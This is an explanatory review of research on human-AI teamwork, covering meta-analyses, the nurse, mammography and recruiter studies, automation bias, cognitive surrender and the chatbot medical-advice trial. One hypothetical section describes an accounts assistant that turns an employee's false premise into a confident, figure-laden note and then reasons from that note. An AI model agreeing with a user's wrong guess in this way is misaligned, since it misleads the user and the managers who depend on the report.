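Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. People who spot fake reviews little better than chance have almost no basis for overruling a program. The person had the last word in over 95% of the systems they studied, so the effect of overrides may also explain part of the pattern. As the AI gets more accurate, overriding it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

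Doctors working with a language model can do worse than the model alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 trial that also did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. Doctors with AI in that trial did do better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

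In the October 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI when the AI was the stronger party. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a strong AI has the most to offer a weaker partner but is also the hardest for the pair to outperform.

Results also varied with the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments gave each party its own part of the job from the start. By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had more experiments of that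 kind and found that dividing the work was associated with larger gains over people alone and better results relative to the stronger party.

In the 2024 analysis, showing people why the AI had reached its answer made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis it was associated with larger gains over people deciding alone.

### How much weight the averages can bear

Vaccaro's team treats these patterns as leads for future experiments. Features can occur together in the same study, so an experiment that divides the work may also recruit professionals, and the analysis cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few findings are likely due to chance.

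The experiments differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. *I*², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than sampling chance, was 93% for the comparison with people alone and 94% for the comparison with the better party. A hospital or an accounts department therefore cannot take −0.35 as a forecast for its own staff.

A few extreme experiments also account for part of the loss. When the researchers dropped the eight outliers among the 54, the estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. Removing outliers barely changed the gain over people alone, which went from 0.53 to 0.45. But smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can mean that small studies with less striking results went unpublished. The researchers found no missing studies to fill in when they applied one standard correction,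 but they accept that this does not settle whether any are missing.

The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review takes time, the AI systems in those papers probably lag behind the ones people use today. The experiments seldom lasted long enough to show how working with AI affects a person's skills. The 54 experiments that measured how the AI performed on its own may also differ systematically from the hundreds that did not.

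Another source of error is that AI agents did nearly all the work of the analysis. They screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to full review, kept 420 and copied out the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and also had a model from a different developer re-examine 30 papers per stage. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro's team warns that models from different families may still make similar errors. This is the nuclear engineers' problem of the dependent checker again, so agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement between independent checkers. It is more reassuring that the result matches the 2024 analysis, which did not depend on this pipeline.

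### No chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments' design may have produced the discouraging result. They reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded what participants had been able to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. A participant might know that the AI was right 73% of the time but have no way to learn which cases it got wrong. Berger's team also cites an argument by Jessica Hullman and others that some experiments gave people too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the correct response.

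Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The reanalysis compared results with and without this feedback, again measuring the pair against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Estimated *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
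| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.)

The estimates are all in the direction we would expect if the objection were right. Among studies with explanations, those with feedback did better by about 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how reliable the AI is. That seems plausible, since a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer as convincing as a right one until people see how such answers turn out.

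The evidence that feedback helps is weaker than the evidence for the shortfall. Only the row for explanations without feedback has an interval that excludes zero, and the most favorable row rests on 24 effect sizes. None of the 74 papers compared a group that received feedback with one that didn't, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger's team accounted for other study features one at a time, but they describe their results as correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. In the three studies for which they found case-by-case records, participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only where the task gave them informative signals to learn from.

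If the objection is right, the pooled averages describe people's first hour with an AI and underestimate what a practised pair can do. Many workplaces resemble the experiments, though. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. The accounts employee would discover the double payment only when somebody reconciled the supplier's statement, perhaps weeks later. Meanwhile, after seeing thirty-nine correct payments, the employee would have come to believe that the assistant could manage alone.

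### Nurses and a misleading prediction

An average over cases also mixes those where the AI was right with those where it was wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University separate these cases with a method they call Joint Activity Testing. People work with the AI on cases where it performs well, passably and badly, and the researchers report how people do for each kind of case.

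*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. Participants worked with no AI, with an AI-generated percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

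Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so a loss can exceed 100%. If participants rated emergency patients four points higher than the others when unaided, a 100% loss would reduce that gap to zero, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that they worried slightly more about the patients who were safe.

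The nurses and the algorithm had different weaknesses, so they should have had much to gain from working together. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, but when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these cases, they misjudged the case too.

Participants could check the prediction against the annotations, but adding the annotations made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and that Rayo thinks it overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Follow-up analyses indicated that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers do not think participants made too little effort or knowingly left the decision to the AI.

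Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, and they rated records on a screen rather than patients in their care. The test was designed to cover the whole range of AI performance, so it can't show how often a working system would mislead a nurse. It does show how poor decisions become when the AI misleads people, an effect that would barely show up in an average over ordinary shifts.

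### What an average leaves out

A rough calculation with the nurses' figures shows why. Suppose every prediction is either good, and improves performance by 60%, or misleading, and worsens it by 108% (the middle of each range). If 20 predictions in 1,000 mislead, the average change is

0.98 × 60% − 0.02 × 108% ≈ +57%

A hospital that looked only at this figure would see a large improvement and buy the system, but its nurses would do worse on 20 patients than if they had ignored its predictions. Even if a third of all predictions were misleading, the average would still be slightly positive.

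The average also gives every patient equal weight, whatever the consequences. A good prediction may get a nurse to a bedside a few minutes sooner, while a misleading one may mean that nobody notices a collapse. With 980 good predictions and 20 misleading ones, the system does more harm than good if the harm from one misleading prediction is more than 49 times the benefit of one good prediction. Whether it is that large depends on the ward and can't be determined from an accuracy score.

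The same caution applies to the pooled analyses, because a pair that gains a little on most cases and fails badly on a few can have the same *g* as a pair that gains evenly on all of them. In AI Frontiers, the researchers recommend that testers report results separately for cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, though they admit that such testing is slower and more expensive than testing the algorithm alone.

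### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can do well together in ordinary work comes from breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. In the other, AI helped decide how many radiologists would read them and marked suspicious areas.

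With AI, screening caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. The rest were interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase. Interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same women, reported 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. Radiologists did 61,248 readings for the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 for the standard group.

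This is augmentation against a demanding baseline, because the comparison was with two radiologists rather than one. The trial could not test for synergy because no group had its X-rays read by AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of AI reading alone, in which the AI caught 73.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of healthy women. At that rate, AI alone would raise about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with about 15 in the Swedish trial. The gap suggests that the radiologists contributed a good deal, but it does not prove it, because the pooled studies used other software, thresholds and populations.

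As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers were in situ (68 with AI, 45 without), meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never become dangerous.

### Which features may explain the success

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim safety report on the trial. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. They first looked at the images without AI marks and then, if the score was 8 or higher, with marks on the suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to call a woman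 back.

Much of the AI's work was therefore to direct human attention, a division of labour of the kind that went with better results in the pooled analysis. In the interim data, only 2,875 of 39,996 examinations scored 10, but they contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, so most of these cancers were in examinations that had a second reader. If the AI scored an examination too low, one radiologist still read it. Radiologists found the other 36 cancers in examinations that only one of them had read.

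The designers also expected the AI to bias the radiologists and tried to use that bias. They reasoned that a radiologist who knows the score will look harder at a high-risk image and be slower to call a woman back over a low-risk one. This helps when the score is informative, as it was here. About one examination in 14 with a score of 10 contained a detected cancer, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. The nurses at Ohio State also relied on their predictions, and did badly on cases where the predictions were misleading. Radiologists might do no better on X-rays chosen because their scores were misleading. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time if AI-supported reading comes to seem safe.

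The radiologists could form their own view by looking at the images without marks, although they had already seen the score. The software also withheld marks from about 70% of examinations, to spare readers distractions and false alarms. The readers were already good at the task, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. If skilled people are better at judging when to overrule an AI, as the 2024 meta-analysis suggests, less experienced readers might gain less from the same software.

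The trial tested all these features as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered, though comparisons between studies help a little. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of different ways to use the software, found that procedures in which AI sorts the examinations, including the Swedish one, left cancer detection about the same and reduced call-backs by 11%. Showing AI marks during a single reading was associated with 31% more cancers found, but that figure comes from two American studies and is compatible with a 10% fall. In Sweden, the sorting may have saved the work, while the marks and scores may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers.

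Radiologists may not need to see the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result, so their first judgements were independent of it. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the examination went to a joint conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach also did better than conventional reading.

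Other screening programmes may not see the gain found in the Swedish trial, which detected 29% more cancers per woman screened. When Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised or paired trials, the average gain was 13%, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. Ciurescu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of AI reading alone varied widely between studies, so they advise every programme to test the software on its own patients first.

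## Why do people accept wrong AI output and reject right output?

People accept wrong AI output and reject right output mainly because they can't tell which is which when they decide. They also have less reason to check a system that is usually reliable, seeing its answer shifts their own judgement towards it, and fluent wording can make an unchecked answer look checked. People can make these errors without being lazy or foolish, because accepting every output is sometimes the best policy they have.

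### Attention moves away from a reliable system

Checking AI output takes effort, and it catches fewer errors as the AI improves. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) presents a simple model of this trade-off. In the model, a person who checks always finds the right answer, so they check only when the expected gain outweighs the effort. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI's answer has a 75% chance of being right, the person checks and is right every time. If it has a 92% chance, accepting it is worth 0.92 on average and checking is worth 0.9, so the person accepts it and is right 92% of the time. The better AI leads to more errors, even though the person chose sensibly in both cases.

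Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI or one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate theirs was. The table shows their results after a practice round. The accuracy and time figures add his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

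| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| about 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| about 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate were less careful than those whose AI was 75% accurate. The less accurate AI made recruiters spend longer on each application, while those with the more accurate AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI.

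The experiment offers only weak evidence for its best-known claim, that recruiters decided worse with the better AI. On the decision whether to interview, the gap was one percentage point and could easily be chance. The gap was larger on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 retelling from the HBS AI Institute, nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in tone as well as in the percentage, since the developers had been "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other.

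Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) became only slightly less frequent, falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, and slightly shorter, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain such a large drop in detection. The readers may have looked in the wrong places, or seen the cancers and dismissed them.

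### The AI's answer becomes an anchor

An anchor is a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues examined how strongly a suggested answer could affect radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

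Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so some of the gap could be because the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder. Sánchez adds that the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, and that its figures don't carry over directly to a working clinic.

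Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the reader and the kind of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had wrongly flagged aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

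Chen's mammography readers improved even when the AI raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of those cases with AI and 21% without it. This may be because readers can inspect a mark on an image and dismiss it, but have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing.

An AI's suggestion can also lead people to re-examine a case. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their assessments after seeing the AI's. When they changed a rating, they said the AI had pointed out something they had missed about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

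### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They studied cognitive surrender in three experiments with 1,372 participants.

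Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o, now an old model, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore the AI.

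The first laboratory experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom had no AI. The others opened the AI chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly in each of the three experiments.

| Group | Without AI | With AI, overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
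|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | about 51% | 71% | 32% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 80%* | 20%* |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 33% | 39% | 71%* | 12%* |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42% | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64% | 63% | 81% | 46% |

(*Only participants who opened the chat at least twice.)

AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. The AI users' confidence did not fall detectably when they had received more wrong answers.

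The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, who could use AI on every question except one, placed at random as a baseline. Contrary to Shaw and Nave's prediction, a 30-second limit didn't make people rely on the AI more. They opened the chat on 50% of questions, compared with 54% without a limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The limit did make people less accurate, with and without AI, and made it harder to recover from a wrong AI answer. In an analysis that pooled the experiments, people who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer found the right one in only 6% of cases under time pressure, about 12 percentage points fewer than otherwise. Much of the difference came from people who rejected the AI's answer but didn't reach the right one themselves.

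In the third experiment, about half of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). Because the same people got both the reward and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Part of the improvement probably came from extra effort, since accuracy without AI rose even more.

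Across the experiments, people who consulted a wrong AI gave its answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, which probably overstates how often people surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and in most groups more than half of people got the questions wrong without help. Some of these people would have given the same answer anyway, and others may have read the AI's explanation and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% in the first experiment, or about one question in seven, is a better measure of the harm.

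People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test tended to resist them. All the questions were the same kind of puzzle. Each participant took part only once, so the experiments can't show how people would respond after months with the same system.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer can also decline to give one, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

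In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where people with AI saw its answer without asking for it, the figures were 35% and 1%.

When nothing depended on accuracy, people with AI answered 9% of questions correctly, and people without it answered 28% correctly. Those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

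Three of the experiments also tested the effect of paying people 10 cents for a right answer, taking away 10 cents for a wrong one and giving nothing for declining. With money at stake, people with AI declined slightly more often, though never more than 8% of the time. They answered 14% to 17% of questions correctly, compared with 7% to 11% when no money was at stake. They also consulted the AI less often in the two experiments where they had a choice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this.

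When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering pays whenever a person is more than 50% sure. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74, so they were generally right to answer by their own estimate, but that estimate was too high. Whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on what participants could have known, and someone who had found AI reliable on other subjects had little reason to expect it to fail on film details. Marcoccia's team argues instead that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

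### Fluent output passes for checked output

One reason people accept wrong AI output is that they take polished writing as a sign of careful work. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney argues that experts judge work partly by whether it fits a familiar pattern, and accept a document without further analysis if it has the right structure, plausible conclusions and a professional tone. This shortcut is reasonable with a human colleague, since someone who writes carefully has often taken care with the facts too. But an AI can write just as smoothly when its facts are wrong.

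The results on confidence fit this account. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. But neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia's team compared fluent answers with clumsy ones, so people may have trusted the AI regardless of its style. Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

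### Rare errors are harder to spot

Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check something every day and never find anything wrong will "tune out". When errors are rare, a checker's suspicions are also less likely to be right. Suppose a checker becomes suspicious of 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, 87% of those suspicions are justified, but if 1% of outputs are wrong, only 14% are justified. A checker whose suspicions are usually groundless has good reason to object less readily, and will then miss more real errors.

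Breast-cancer screening shows a similar pattern. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than in ordinary screening. The original screening assessments had caught a markedly smaller share of the cancers and correctly cleared a markedly larger share of the healthy women than the study's readers did. This would be expected if radiologists want stronger evidence when cancer is rare. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because the study also differed from routine screening in other ways, such as not showing readers earlier images.

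If the same holds for AI errors, they are easier to catch in most of the experiments on over-reliance than they are at work. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set in Dratsch's study, about half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and almost always in Marcoccia's. People using a more accurate system would meet fewer errors but might miss a larger share of them.

### Nothing marks the wrong outputs

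To accept every right output and reject every wrong one, a person would need a "God's eye view" of the AI's mistakes, as the psychology magazine In-Mind puts it in *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*. Most people have only a general sense of how far to trust the system, and they apply it to good and bad outputs alike. Someone who moves halfway towards every AI estimate moves too little when the estimate is right and too far when it is wrong, so the same habit can produce both under-reliance and over-reliance.

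In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

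Agarwal and colleagues tested which mistakes would best explain this pattern and found two. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call "automation neglect". The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, which is the correlation neglect described earlier. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight can reduce its benefit but can't make it harmful, so the harm is best explained by radiologists counting the same evidence twice.

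The patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The researchers calculated that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, later described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025).

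### Rejecting right output

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also show how much people can lose by trusting an AI too little. One group knew that its AI was right more than 99% of the time but followed only 85% of its recommendations, and so got about 15% of decisions wrong unnecessarily. This AI improved experienced recruiters' accuracy by 11 percentage points and inexperienced recruiters' by 17. Collins points out that recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time could have matched it by always following it, but they were right only 74% of the time. These losses are much larger than the one-point gap between the groups with better and worse AI, although the experiment is famous as a warning about over-reliance.

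In-Mind suggests several reasons people intervene. The person responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving everything can feel like not doing the job. People also tend to underestimate an AI even when they have seen its accuracy figures, and may dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person.

Overriding a highly accurate AI can easily add errors, as the earlier count of overrides showed, and the article argues that it usually does. Whether an override helps depends on who is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, against 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07), so most overrides would be mistakes.

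But overriding an AI that is usually right can still help. Suppose the person has special information about one case, such as the supplier's telephone call about the cancelled invoice, and is 99% likely to be right about it. If the AI disagrees, the chance that the person is right falls to 92%. When errors are independent, the person should override the AI whenever they are more reliable than it is on that case, whatever their average accuracy.

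### Can accepting everything be rational?

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". If the AI is better than the person, and the person has no way to tell which of its answers are wrong, always following it gives the fewest mistakes. Suppose again that the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. A person who used their own judgement on a random tenth of cases would be right 88% of the time overall (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70%), and each further override would lower that figure on average.

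This reasoning applies even to their experiments, where the AI was wrong half the time. In four of the five groups in the table, people did five to seven percentage points better with AI than without it, because they found the questions so hard on their own. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the figures without AI in the second and third experiments come from a single question per person. The fifth group, which had rewards and feedback, was right 64% of the time without AI, so it had little to gain from an AI that was right half the time.

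Still, participants could have done better, because it was possible to tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Anyone who adds the prices of a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat gets $1.20 and can see that the answer is wrong. Accepting every answer is hard to defend when the check is so quick.

An AI's accuracy can also vary by subject, so a reputation based on some subjects can mislead people on others. Someone who relies on an AI because it is usually right may do well in general but very badly on film details.

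We have so far ignored that some errors are more serious than others and that checking costs money. A check is worth making when the chance of an error times the share of errors the check would catch times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose one batch of payments in 100 contains a mistake that would cost $2,000, and reading the list would catch half of these mistakes. Reading it then saves $10 per batch on average, which justifies a few minutes of an employee's time. If the mistake would cost only $100, the average saving is 50 cents, which does not.

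The person who checks the AI's output often doesn't bear the loss from an error. In the invoice case, the employee would have spent time checking and the company would have saved the money, so closing the message unread could suit the employee but not the company. Accepting every payment may well have been the best policy for invoices the employee knew nothing about. But the employee had better information than the assistant about the packaging supplier, and could use it only by opening the list.

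## How do a person's mistakes and an AI's replies reinforce each other?

An AI can reinforce a person's mistake by basing its reply on the mistake, if the person then treats the reply as support. Even if the AI reasons correctly from what the person typed, its answer can be wrong because the person left out a fact or stated something false.

### How one false premise grows

Suppose that a week after the invoices went out, the accounts employee notices that packaging costs look high for the month. The exchange with the assistant might go like this:

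1. The employee types that the company must have ordered more packaging than usual, and asks for a note explaining the increase to the finance director. The premise is false, and the request leaves out the supplier's phone call about the delivery that never came.
2. The assistant searches the ledger, finds two paid invoices where there is usually one, and treats them as two deliveries. Nothing in the ledger contradicts this.
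3. The assistant's note repeats the employee's guess in a more convincing form, with invoice numbers, dates and a percentage.
4. The employee was only fairly sure before, but now sees figures that fit the guess and takes them as confirmation.
5. The employee asks how much to raise next quarter's packaging budget. The assistant now works from its own note as well as the ledger.

The double payment has now produced a wrong explanation and is about to produce a wrong budget.

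The more often the assistant would agree with a wrong guess, the less its note should reassure the employee. Suppose the employee is 70% sure, and the assistant agrees with right guesses 95% of the time. If it agrees with only 10% of wrong guesses, its agreement should raise the employee's confidence to 96%. If it agrees with 60% of them, its agreement should raise that confidence only to 79%. An employee who assumes the 10% rate when the true rate is 60% will be far too confident. This is a form of correlation neglect, which is treating related evidence as independent, but here the employee's own wording made the reply depend on the guess.

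### Where a medical conversation loses information

In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much information is lost when ordinary people consult a chatbot. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each of the 1,298 participants, all UK adults, imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

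The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often a model named at least one relevant condition when it had the full text, and how often one came up when a person described the case.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In their final answers, people using these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

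So the conversations lost information in both directions, and some of it never reached the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about the same headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they could get.

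The loss between the chatbot's replies and people's final answers was larger. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but reached only about a third of final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, little better than picking at random from the conditions the chatbot mentioned. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because an answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, which favours longer lists.

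The participants also worked from a written description that listed every symptom. Real patients may not have such a list, but the participants had less reason than a frightened patient to describe the symptoms fully. Replacing the participants with a simulated patient hid much of the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to people's scores.

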